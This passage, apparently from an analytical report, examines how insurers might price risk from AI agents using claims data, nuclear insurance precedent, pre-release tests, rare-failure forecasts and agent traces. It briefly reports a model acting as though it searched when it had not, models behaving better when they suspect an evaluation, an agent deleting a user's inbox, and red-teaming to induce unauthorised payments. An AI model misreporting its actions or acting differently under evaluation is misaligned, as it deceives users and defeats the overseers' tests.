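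Checking whether the ratio stays stable from one model to the next would take more data than finding the difference in risk. An insurer would need about 4,900 policy-years in each class on each model to tell whether the ratio had fallen from 3 to 1.5. Few models are likely to stay in use long enough to provide that much data. For at least some years, an insurer that assumes a stable ratio will therefore have to justify the assumption with an argument about how agents fail. It should still record the model version with every claim, because it could never test the argument without that record.

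### The data that exist

Many AI incidents have been reported, but few reports include the facts an actuary needs. Trout and colleagues know of almost no public incident databases that give exact costs in dollars. Many disputes settle privately. Agents also often fail without crashing and keep producing plausible but wrong results, so some businesses will not know they have had a loss.

Even a well-known incident can be hard to classify. Li recounts how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Reconstructing what the agent had done or why was not straightforward. To add the case to its tables, an insurer would have to decide what an inbox is worth and whether the agent's wide access, its instructions or the model caused the loss.

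Incident counts depend heavily on which cases are included. Trout and colleagues mention about 800 AI-related lawsuits by US consumers in 2025 alone. When they filtered a university's litigation database for cases about generative AI and similar systems, they found 173 from 2023 through 2025.

Trout and colleagues included those 173 suits in an attempt to measure incidents against use, as road deaths are measured per mile driven. They built two indices that start at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: reports in a public incident database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. The disclosures include banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, with double weight on the spending.

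Incidents had grown by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. When Trout and colleagues left out one or two series at a time, incidents per unit of use still fell in 44 of 45 combinations.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its data. Three annual figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. The incident index mixes actual harms with blocked attempts at misuse and unproven allegations, and a company that looks harder for misuse will report more of it. Most of the usage figures cover consumers, and businesses have good reason not to disclose their failures.

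Trout and colleagues also suspect that the public database misses a growing share of incidents, because journalists lose interest as AI becomes routine. If the share of incidents that reach the index had fallen by a factor of five, that alone would account for the whole improvement. The one comparison that uses figures from a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times and ChatGPT messages 5.8 times, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about 12%. Increased effort to detect misuse may explain part of the gap between this result and the combined index, but an underwriter would be unwise to offer an 80% discount based on that index.

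The index can't be used to compare the two shops, because none of its series records what an agent was allowed to do or how broad its goal was. A comparison needs separate incident and usage data for each class. The overall incident rate can fall even while the rate for open-ended agents rises. Suppose open-ended agents do 5% of all tasks. If their incident rate doubles from 3 to 6 per thousand tasks while the rate for bounded agents falls from 1 to 0.2, the combined rate falls from 1.1 to 0.49.

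Better reporting would not automatically fix this. Trout and colleagues propose a preliminary list of fields for a shared database. The list includes the model, the kind of harm, the estimated loss and the root cause, but has no separate field for permissions or the breadth of the task.

Trout and colleagues are more confident that the worst losses are growing. Their examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a Minnesota solar company blamed false statements by Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Neither system needed wide permissions to cause trouble, which is another reason not to assume that every narrow deployment is cheap to insure. A few striking cases cannot show how often such losses happen. But if large losses are growing while small ones become rarer, an average of past claims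 will understate the large losses, which matter most for the operations agent.

### How nuclear insurers managed with few losses

An article in the newsletter AI Frontiers calls the lack of historical data the core challenge of insuring AI. Insurers have sold cover for new technologies before they had much of a record, which counts against some people's view that there can be no price without a history. Zhu points out that cyber insurance grew with the help of scenarios and exposure assessments before extensive claims data existed, but Trout and colleagues describe volatile premiums and many businesses priced out of the market. Nuclear power is a better test than cyber insurance because its worst losses are so rare and so large.

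By the end of 1971, the American pools that insured nuclear plants against damage had earned about $47 million in premiums over thirteen years and had incurred nearly $15 million in losses and related expenses. The largest single loss was about $3.5 million. But many policies had limits of $100 million, so one accident could still have cost more than twice all those premiums. McClure explains in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* how five actuaries dealt with this risk.

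The actuaries divided each loss at $5 million. The part below $5 million was a "normal" loss, and they gave full weight to the pools' record of such losses. The part above was an "excess" loss, and there had never been one. The actuaries set aside half of the money for claims to cover excess losses. Data on large fires suggested that half was too much, but the actuaries followed the judgement of engineers and underwriters, who thought that contamination made a catastrophe more likely.

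For the excess part they used a credibility formula of the same shape as Bühlmann's, with premiums earned in place of years:

*Z* = *P* ÷ (*P* + $500 million)

They chose the $500 million rather than calculating it from variances. They wanted a large volume of premium before experience was given half the weight, and they expected the pools to have earned about that much by 1982. In McClure's sample calculation, $48 million of premium gives the record of excess losses a weight of 10%. The starting price was still a judgement, and the formula was meant to control how quickly experience would replace that judgement.

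The pools deliberately kept rates steady. A single loss of $50 million in 1972 would have raised rates by 6%, while $12 million of smaller losses would have raised them by 12.7%. The pools applied one adjustment to every plant in the country, whatever its own history, because individual records would have produced either wild swings in rates or a formula that hardly responded. The example of the two shops suggests the same conclusion about experience rating.

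An insurer could use the method for agents by giving full weight to the frequent small claims and setting aside an amount based on judgment for losses above, say, $100,000. That would be more honest than using an average based on 23 claims, but it would not show whether the insurer should set aside three times or ten times as much for an operations agent as for a refund agent.

The evidence that nuclear insurers judged risk well is fairly good but imprecise. A premium implies a chance of loss. If 65% of the refund agent's $3,080 premium is available to pay a $200,000 claim, the implied chance is 1%. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a retrospective study that made this calculation from nuclear premiums. According to Trout and colleagues, the insurers had put serious accidents at roughly one in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude,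 while a government report of the time had said one in 20,000. But an estimate of the right order of magnitude can still be wrong by a factor of three, which is as large as the supposed difference between the two shops.

Differences in premium between individual nuclear plants came from engineers' inspections. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers liability to the public, inspects sites during design, construction and operation, partly to obtain information for rating. The findings can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium, which accounts for the differences of up to about 40% that Trout and colleagues report. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that the pool's ratings correlate with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index that the industry's own institute compiles. These correlations suggest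 that the inspectors noticed real differences in safety. There were too few accidents to check the ratings against losses, so the correlations don't show that 40% was the right amount.

With a surcharge of the same size, the insurer of the two shops could charge about $4,310 to cover the operations agent, compared with $3,080 for the refund agent. Nuclear practice is therefore a fair precedent for charging somewhat more based on an inspection, but it offers much less support for a premium of $9,230.

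Several conditions made even the modest differences possible, and the market for insuring agents meets only some of them. The nuclear insurers pooled their money and faced little competition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this monopoly, which the state allowed, let them recover the cost of an accident through many years of later premiums. Insurers of agents compete, so one that builds up a large reserve for disasters may lose its customers to a cheaper rival before one happens.

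Nuclear insurers also knew the most they could lose. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the total liability of plant owners, and NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the private cover for each reactor site at $500 million today. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, treats the arrangement as a partnership between insurers, power companies and the federal government. An insurer can set its own limit without government help. If it caps the operations agent's cover at $200,000, it would owe at most that much for a $3 million transfer, and the shop would bear the rest of the loss.

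Stability is the condition that agents most clearly fail. The commentator aashishreddy argues that reactor designs changed little, physics limited how reactors could fail, and earlier incidents helped insurers calibrate their models. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development and learning takes about fifty years for nuclear plants and eight months for agents. An engineer's report on a reactor could stay useful for years, but a report on either shop's agent might be out of date at the next model release.

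Agents have one advantage over reactors because there could be a great many of them. Small claims from thousands of shops would accumulate far faster than the nuclear pools' losses did, and an insurer could correct its prices for ordinary errors within a year or two. To price large losses, it would still need something like an engineer's inspection. The inspector could check the refund agent's $200 cap much as an engineer checks a safety valve, but would have to run the operations agent and observe what it does.

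## Pricing from tests before deployment

An insurer can test an agent before selling cover instead of waiting for claims. It can run the current version of the refund agent through thousands of refund requests, count the mistakes and calculate an error rate within days. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use such results in place of the claims tables they lack.

### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues set out a schematic formula:

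premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms are the cost of an incident, the chance of one per unit of use, and the amount of use, which together make up the expected loss. The underwriter then adjusts for the system's features and safeguards, for the sector (a mistake in financial services tends to cost more than one in stock control), and for losses that could affect many customers at once. The division works as in the earlier examples, except that those also allowed for expenses.

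Performance evaluations give the probability of failure by measuring how often a system fails under the conditions expected in use. To estimate severity, Trout and colleagues would start with the cost of similar incidents that didn't involve AI, such as a data breach caused by an employee. They would also use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, to find out how bad a failure can be. For exposure, they prefer a direct measure of use, such as the volume of text a system processes, because a company's revenue is a poor indicator of how much work its agents do. They consider benchmarks, the standard test suites that developers use to compare models, less useful for pricing.

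Suppose the refund agent handles 100,000 cases a year. In 5,000 test cases it wrongly pays 25 refunds, which average $60. Its error rate is 0.5%, so wrong refunds should cost about $30,000 a year. With the three adjustments set to 1 and the earlier 35% for expenses and profit, the premium would be about $46,150. The insurer can calculate this without claims history or a view about the model's goals, though most shops would rather bear such small losses themselves.

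Severity is harder to measure. If a red team persuaded the operations agent to send $3 million to a stranger, that would be the worst result the testers found, whereas the formula uses an average. Using $3 million as the severity, with the same 3% chance of a claim, would raise the agent's expected loss from $6,000 to $90,000. To work out the average, the underwriter would have to know how often criminals make similar attempts and how often they succeed. Red teaming is better at showing which losses are unlikely. Trout and colleagues argue that an agent that refuses unauthorised payments under sustained attack has a smaller range of possible losses.

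Multiplying the terms can also count a safeguard twice. If the first shop adds a check that halves wrong refunds, a test of the finished system will already show half as many. An underwriter who also gave a 50% discount for the check would cut the premium to a quarter of its original level. The adjustment for system specifications should therefore cover only features the tests didn't exercise, such as the shop's ability to recover a payment.

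### Turning test results into cover

Trout and three of the co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for agents. The company also publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. To earn the certificate, a business must pass technical tests of its agent and an audit of its controls, and then repeat the tests every quarter.

Trout and colleagues recommend much the same routine for the whole industry. Auditors would examine the safeguards, staff procedures and legal policies, give the business time to fix any problems, and then check again. A business that didn't fix them would pay more or lose its cover. An insurer could use the certificate to decide whom to cover and the scores behind it to adjust the price. If both shops passed, the certificate alone wouldn't distinguish between them. Trout and colleagues similarly point out that a certified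 agent trading for a brokerage poses very different risks from one summarising documents for a law firm.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered a narrower product since 2018. The seller of an AI system promises customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re assesses the system and agrees to pay if performance falls short. Suppose the refund agent's seller promises that no more than 1% of refunds will be wrong. With 25 errors in 5,000 test cases, the true error rate probably lies between 0.32% and 0.74%. If real customers resemble the test cases, the chance that the true rate is above 1% is well under one in a thousand. If the seller promised 0.6% instead, the chance of exceeding that limit would be about one in five, and the guarantee would cost much more.

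The guarantee works because each refund request has a right answer that someone can check. An insurer would struggle to write one for an agent told to "reduce customer losses", because the result may take months to appear and depends partly on the shop's prices and its competitors.

### What a clean test record proves

Failures that cause large claims should be rare enough that none occur in a test. If an agent has a chance *p* of failing on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%. It is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, or about 0.06% for 5,000 clean runs. An agent that passed all 5,000 could therefore still fail up to about 60 times in a year of 100,000 runs.

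The usefulness of that bound depends on how much a failure can cost. If each failure is a wrong refund of at most $200, 60 failures cost no more than $12,000. If each could cost $200,000, the total could reach $12 million. In earlier examples, the refund agent had a 1% chance each year of causing a $200,000 claim. An insurer would need about 30 million clean runs to support that figure by testing alone.

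An upper bound is also not a best estimate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) handles counts of zero by adding half a failure and one run, a common convention. After 5,000 runs without a failure, this gives a rate of 0.01%, or ten failures a year. Another common convention adds one failure and two runs, which gives twenty failures a year. Two competent actuaries could therefore use the same test record and calculate expected losses that differ by a factor of two.

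All these figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A tester who repeats 50 customer messages 100 times each has 5,000 runs but has learned little about how the agent would handle a different message.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers have tried to get more out of small tests by measuring near misses. A model's answer to a question is either acceptable or not, but the question also has some probability of producing a bad answer, and researchers can measure that probability even when no bad answer appears. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with risk. For the riskiest questions, they expect a straight-line relationship:

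log(share of questions with a higher score) ≈ *a* × score + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to estimate the score of the riskiest question in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source, but they note that attackers may adapt to the model, as a dishonest customer of the refund shop probably would.

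Testing a model only once on each request can be misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74% at least once when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each.

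Drawing 10,000 answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers built a deliberately unsafe version of each model and corrected for the difference. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. The researchers then count each such answer from the unsafe version as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 tries they would expect 50 of these answers, which count as 0.05 failures and give the correct rate of one in 10,000. They estimated rates of about that size from 500 samples. But they needed access to the models' internals, which the two shops don't have, and they found that innocent rewording could change a request's risk by orders of magnitude.

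A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten is useful to a developer who wants warning of a problem, but much less so to an insurer trying to price a threefold difference in risk between the two shops.

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, got closer by using real conversations. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They then used an automated grader to check the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check their forecasts. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. Where a rate had changed by at least half, the forecasts were right about the direction of the change 84% of the time.

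The researchers' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product. Engineers could fix these differences, but a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would still probably not appear in a test of one million.

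The study also found that, for GPT-5.4, the simulations were no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. They were more accurate, though, for most of the rates that changed substantially. An insurer might therefore start from last year's error rates and use new tests to look for large changes, at least for ordinary misbehaviour in chat.

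### How risk grows with the length of a run

An insurer could justify different prices for short and long runs without knowing the agent's goals. If each step has a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, a run of 20 steps fails 0.2% of the time and a run of 2,000 steps about 18% of the time. If failures cost the same, the insurer should charge about 90 times as much for the longer run.

The insurer shouldn't necessarily charge the second shop 90 times as much for the year, because the number of failures also depends on how many runs each agent makes. If the refund agent makes 100,000 short runs in a year, about 200 will fail. If the operations agent makes one long run a day, about 66 will fail. A higher price per step would be fair only if the failure rate per step rose during a run.

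The best-known data come from the research organisation METR, which times skilled people on tasks and then measures the length of task an agent can complete half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that these data fit well with a constant failure rate for each minute the task takes a person. If so, an agent's chance of success would halve with each fixed increase in task length, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The actual ratio was lower. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, Ord gives 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, and METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the 80% lengths at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% lengths.

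In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted curves that allow the failure rate to change during a task, and the rate appeared to fall for every model. In these curves, the rate falls if a parameter, *k*, is below 1, stays constant if it equals 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI models were around 0.6.

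Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't establish this, because some tasks are harder than others. If half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 0.01% chance, the average starts at about 0.5% a step. After 100 steps, many runs of the harder tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is below 0.3%, even though no task has become safer.

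Zhao tried to separate the two explanations by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If tasks differ greatly, an agent should tend to succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. None of the main results gave clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five most capable models in METR's earlier data release, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the later release, the direction depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also suggests that the apparent rise may occur because tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Testing this would require experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

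More direct experiments suggest that the answer varies between models. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answer without reasoning first, but Qwen3 was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn when allowed to reason.

The uncertainty has a large effect on price. The table holds the risk of a 20-step run at 0.2% and changes only *k*.

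| Failure rate during a run | *k* | Chance that a 2,000-step run fails | Compared with a 20-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.6 | 3% | 16 times |
| Stays constant | 1 | 18% | 91 times |
| Rises | 1.5 | 86% | 430 times |

An insurer can therefore justify charging more for a long run than for a short one, since the risk is greater in every row, but it can't yet justify a particular multiple. METR also counts any unfinished task as a failure, whereas an insurer pays only if someone suffers a loss. An operations agent that gives up halfway through a job may cost the shop nothing.

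Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt can matter as much as the number of steps in the task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task made up of several stages. In its example, testers start an agent ten times at each of four stages, and it never gets past any of them. Based on those results, the agent could make 169 attempts after deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, if every setback sends it back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

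An agent that keeps its progress after a setback needs four successes in total, while one that starts again needs four in a row. With a 1% chance of success at each stage and 100 attempts, the first has about a 1.8% chance of finishing and the second about one in a million. The refund agent starts afresh with each customer, but the operations agent's emails and database changes remain after a setback. A clean test record therefore justifies less confidence in the operations agent, even if the testers did the same work on both.

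### Work that nobody can list in advance

The refund shop has thousands of past customer requests. A tester can run the agent on a random sample of them and use the failure rate to estimate next year's, provided the customers don't change much.

The second shop can't supply an equivalent sample, because its agent chooses many of its own tasks and its actions affect what it faces later. For example, if it offers a discount to everyone who complains, more customers will complain. If a tester wrote a hundred plausible scenarios and the agent failed in four, the insurer couldn't use 4% as the probability in the premium formula, because nobody knows how often each scenario would occur in a year of work or which scenarios the tester left out.

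Even a good sample can miss some kinds of failure, but statisticians can estimate the chance that the next case will reveal a new one. If 5,000 refund cases include 12 kinds of failure that each occurred only once, that chance is about 12 in 5,000, or 0.24%. The estimate relies on one-off failures because a test that finds many of them has probably missed others. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. Their method keeps an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid however often the tester checks it.

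The method was tested on nearly 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which 538 kinds of failure had been identified. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. Refund requests are more alike than coding jobs, so the refund agent would probably need fewer cases to reach the same bound. It is unclear how to apply the method to the operations agent, because the method requires separate sessions drawn from a fixed mix of tasks, and that agent has one continuous run in which the tasks keep changing.

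Li and colleagues also point out that if a failure can do unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected cost of unseen failures, because an event too rare to detect could still be ruinous. The refund agent's $200 cap makes a limit possible. If testing shows that the chance of an unseen failure is below 0.1% a case, and each one costs at most $200, then the expected cost of unseen failures is at most 20 cents a case, or $20,000 a year. The insurer can't do this calculation for the operations agent, which has no cap. But the refund agent's cap covers only wrong refunds, so it wouldn't limit the damages if the agent sent one customer's address to another.

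Better simulation may narrow the gap between the two agents. Williams and colleagues also replayed the work of coding agents inside OpenAI, using another model to imitate the files and services that the agents had used. The imitation fooled a judging model 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had only basic information. The rate rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had the original code, records of past responses and read-only access to live services. The second shop could perhaps build a similar copy of its email and databases, but it would still have to guess how customers and suppliers would respond to an agent that had been writing to them for months.

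### Reasons to distrust the results

A model may behave better when it suspects a test, which would lead the insurer to underestimate losses. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that one pre-release model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Using real work as test material reduces the problem. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from ordinary use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for their replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. The refund shop can replay its old cases too. The operations agent needs invented scenarios, which a model is more likely to recognise as tests, so its test results are probably less reliable as well as less complete.

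Results also go out of date when the model changes. The insurer can repeat the tests, but if each run costs 10 cents, 5,000 runs every quarter cost $2,000 a year. At about that cost, the refund shop would do just as well paying the flat premium for both kinds of agent. Shops that use the same supplier's refund agent could share the cost if they kept the same settings. Sharing would be harder for the second shop, because its agent works with that shop's own databases, staff and customers.

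A company that both tests agents and sells the insurance has mixed incentives. An insurer that must pay the claims has good reason to test carefully, and Trout and colleagues argue that this financial stake makes insurers useful to AI auditing more broadly. The argument is weaker if the tester earns fees or commission while another company pays the claims, because the tester can then attract customers with lenient tests without bearing the losses. Buyers and insurers should therefore ask who pays the claims before they rely on a certificate. Independent evaluators could also help.

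Some insurance professionals doubt that current tests are suitable. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published *Anthropic's Fourth Way: Why Restricted AI Models Are a Challenge for Insurers*. Mixides (2026) reports in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* that the broker found current evaluations were not designed for underwriting and tend to emphasise measured performance over behaviour in real conditions. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security, told Global Reinsurance that insurers could end up charging for uncertainty instead of actual risk. The broker wants tests that use real inputs, include attacks and continue as developers update their models. It also wants them to measure how consistently a model decides, how it fails, and whether many deployments could fail together.

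Much of this criticism concerns benchmarks, which score a model's capability on fixed tasks (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). A shop that replays its own refund cases already meets part of Gallagher Re's request. The criticism applies more strongly to the operations agent, for which an underwriter may have little beyond benchmark scores and invented scenarios.

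The most useful evidence would be a comparison of agents' test scores with their later claims. Trout and colleagues expect the first years of auditing to teach insurers which evaluations best predict losses, so they treat the question as open. Answering it will take many customers, because even if claim rates differed as much between high and low scorers as between the two kinds of shop, an insurer would need the same 780 or so policy-years in each group. Williams and colleagues did compare test results with what happened after release, but they counted misbehaviour rather than financial losses. Their worst forecast concerned a model that used its browser as a calculator, which would rarely lead to a claim.

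## Pricing from records of what the agent does

Nobody can list the operations agent's tasks in advance, but software can record them as it works. A trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls and messages in one run. Traces accumulate much faster than claims. A refund shop that handles 500 cases a day produces about 180,000 traces a year, while its chance of producing a claim is 1%.

Xu and colleagues have a method for calculating a price from a trace. They price each episode (a single customer's run) separately, because the same action can be harmless in one business and ruinous in another.

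### From a log to an expected claim

The method first sorts each tool call into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, changing a database, moving money or deleting. It uses fixed rules that match words in the commands, so the same log always gives the same result. Matching words can lead to crude mistakes, such as treating code that contains financial terms as a financial action.

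Each action then gets a score based on how irreversible it is, how much it affects (its "blast radius"), how uncertain the agent was, when in the run it happened, and how clearly the log would link a loss to it.

action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of the other four

The formula multiplies the other factors by irreversibility, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. Reading scores 0 for irreversibility, a database entry that can be rolled back 0.20, an email 0.80, a committed payment 0.90 and a permanent deletion 1.00. The weights depend on the kind of work. In finance, half the weight goes to how clearly the log shows the cause, because claims adjusters will need that evidence.

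The score for the whole run, *R*, gives extra weight to the worst actions, so that one dangerous step doesn't disappear among many harmless ones:

*R* = 0.6 × average action score + 0.4 × average of the worst fifth

A standard S-shaped curve converts *R* into a chance of failure:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*))

The 3 and the 6 are defaults that an insurer would refit for each field using runs with known outcomes. Finally, the method multiplies *p* by the amount the policy would pay after the deductible (the first part of a loss, which the customer bears) and up to the limit. It reduces the result if the cause would be hard to prove or if the customer has agreed to share the loss.

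Suppose each shop's agent makes a run of four reads followed by a payment. The refund agent pays a customer $150, and the operations agent pays a supplier's invoice for $80,000. Xu and colleagues assume that the assets at stake average $12,000 for customer support and $250,000 for financial operations, and their default rules derive the deductible and limit from those figures. The table adds invented values for blast radius and sets uncertainty at 0.40 and the clarity of the cause at 0.90 for both payments.

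| Step | Refund agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Class of the last action | Financial | Financial |
| Irreversibility | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Blast radius | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Score of the payment | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Score of the run, *R* | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Chance of failure, *p* | 27% | 30% |
| Loss if the payment is wrong | $150 | $80,000 |
| Deductible | $600 | $2,000 |
| Amount the policy would pay | $0 | $78,000 |
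| Expected claim | $0 | about $21,200 |

The two runs get almost the same score because both end in a payment that is hard to reverse. Nearly all the difference between their expected claims comes from the amount of money at stake.

An expected claim of $21,200 on one invoice is far too high, because the default curve sets the failure rate for such runs at 30%. It gives even a run that only reads files a 4.7% chance of failure. If one such payment in a thousand went wrong, the expected claim would be about $70. The curve therefore affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, and fitting it requires records of which runs failed.

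The refund agent's $0 is misleading too, because the formula prices one run at a time. No single wrong refund can exceed the deductible, but a fault that caused a thousand of them would cost the shop $150,000. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that adding up losses across runs would need a separate calibration.

### How well the method predicts losses

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 episodes from their simulated market. A flat price for the product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the trace-based price differed from it by $569.

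That improvement doesn't show that the method can predict real claims. For each simulated episode, the program first drew a hidden chance of failure. It generated the trace's features from that number, with some random noise, and set the "true" loss by multiplying the same number by the average cost for that kind of task. A formula based on those features therefore recovers a number the program put into them. The $569 mainly reflects how much noise the program added and how well the formula's form suited the simulation.

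Even these accurate prices didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent. Without a sufficient charge for rare large losses, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in at most 4.5% of simulated periods. A heavy charge for the worst 5% of losses raised that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

The team also used 1,000 real traces of coding agents' work from the SWE-smith collection. No claims had been filed for them, so the team used fixed rules to assign each trace a customer, an asset value and a loss. It based the price on the same information. When the team calibrated prices on three kinds of customer and tested them on the fourth, the error still fell, from $6,080 to $1,890 in the hardest case. This is some evidence that the formula works for kinds of customer it wasn't calibrated on, provided the rules assign the right losses.

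An expert reviewed the labels on 300 of the coding traces and accepted 295 unchanged. The labels were already filled in, and agreeing with a suggested answer is easier than reaching it independently. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss for only 53.7% of the traces and partly endorsed it for the rest. Xu and colleagues take the review as support for the labelling rules, but not for the size of the dollar figures.

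In one test that did use real outcomes, the team scored 5,000 coding runs for risk and checked which had failed at their task. They report an AUC of 0.637, which means that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls did slightly better, at 0.676, but its scores would be hard to explain to a customer.

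The score *R* alone reached only 0.548. The 0.637 result must use something besides *R*, because refitting the curve either leaves the ranking of the runs unchanged or exactly reverses it, and neither can explain the gap.

A weak predictor can still help an insurer sort runs into groups with different prices. Suppose failures are rare and the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of the same width. The riskier half of runs would then fail about 2.2 times as often as the safer half with an AUC of 0.637, and about 1.3 times as often with an AUC of 0.548. The larger ratio could justify a noticeable difference in price if claims rose in proportion to failed tasks, but nobody has checked whether they do. They may not, because a coding agent that finishes its job, for example, may still leak a password.

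For the refund agent, the relationship might reverse. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, runs in which the agent did little sometimes failed because the rules had stopped it from acting. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund has failed at its task, but the shop is unlikely to make an insurance claim for it.

### Using the trace to prevent a loss

Traces may be more useful for stopping losses than for pricing them. Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent that repairs date-handling code and then alters a company's live database without a trial run. Its first eight steps are nearly harmless. The ninth step, changing the database, raises the estimated chance of failure from 5.9% to 22.6%. Under the formula, insuring this one run would cost $12,324, with $29,200 at stake. An alert set at 15% would instead halt the agent before it changed the database, and Xu and colleagues put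 the cost of an engineer's review at $80.

On the 1,000 coding traces, reviewing a run whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, with 18.8% of runs reviewed. A simpler rule that intervened in every deletion, database change or financial action affected 25.7% of runs and prevented less loss. The dollar figures again come from the team's own rules, but an insurer can tell without an exact loss estimate that an $80 review is worthwhile before an irreversible change to a live database.

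### Does pricing require a defined role?

Xu and colleagues offer a theorem about when traces can improve on a flat price. Suppose an insurer has records of *n* episodes and fits two pricing rules to them. One uses only the identity of the product, and the other also uses facts about the customer and the trace. Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be their average squared errors on new episodes. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

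*E*₁ − *E*₂ ≥ Δ − *c* *B*² *M*² √((*d* log *n* + log(1/*δ*)) ÷ *n*)

Δ is the improvement the insurer would get if it knew exactly how traces relate to losses. The term after the minus sign allows for the error in estimating that relationship from limited data. *B* is the largest possible claim, *M* limits the size of the features, *c* is a constant, and *d* is the number of features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the traces are sure to help once *n* reaches the order of *B*⁴*M*⁴*d* ÷ Δ².

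A defined role limits *d*, since the number of features can't exceed the number recorded per step times the maximum number of steps. With ten features per step, a refund run of five steps has at most 50 features, while an operations run of 2,000 steps has up to 20,000. All else equal, the insurer would need about 400 times as many episodes for the operations agent. An agent with no limit on its tools or running time has no limit on *d*. Xu and colleagues conclude that "General-purpose agents are not insurable objects by themselves."

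The theorem is too weak to support that conclusion. It gives a sufficient condition for traces to improve the price, but doesn't show that the condition is necessary. If the estimation error is larger than Δ, the right-hand side is negative, but the real improvement could still be positive. The theorem also only compares one price with another, so it doesn't establish whether an insurer could set an adequate price by charging every operations agent the average cost of its class, without using any features of the trace.

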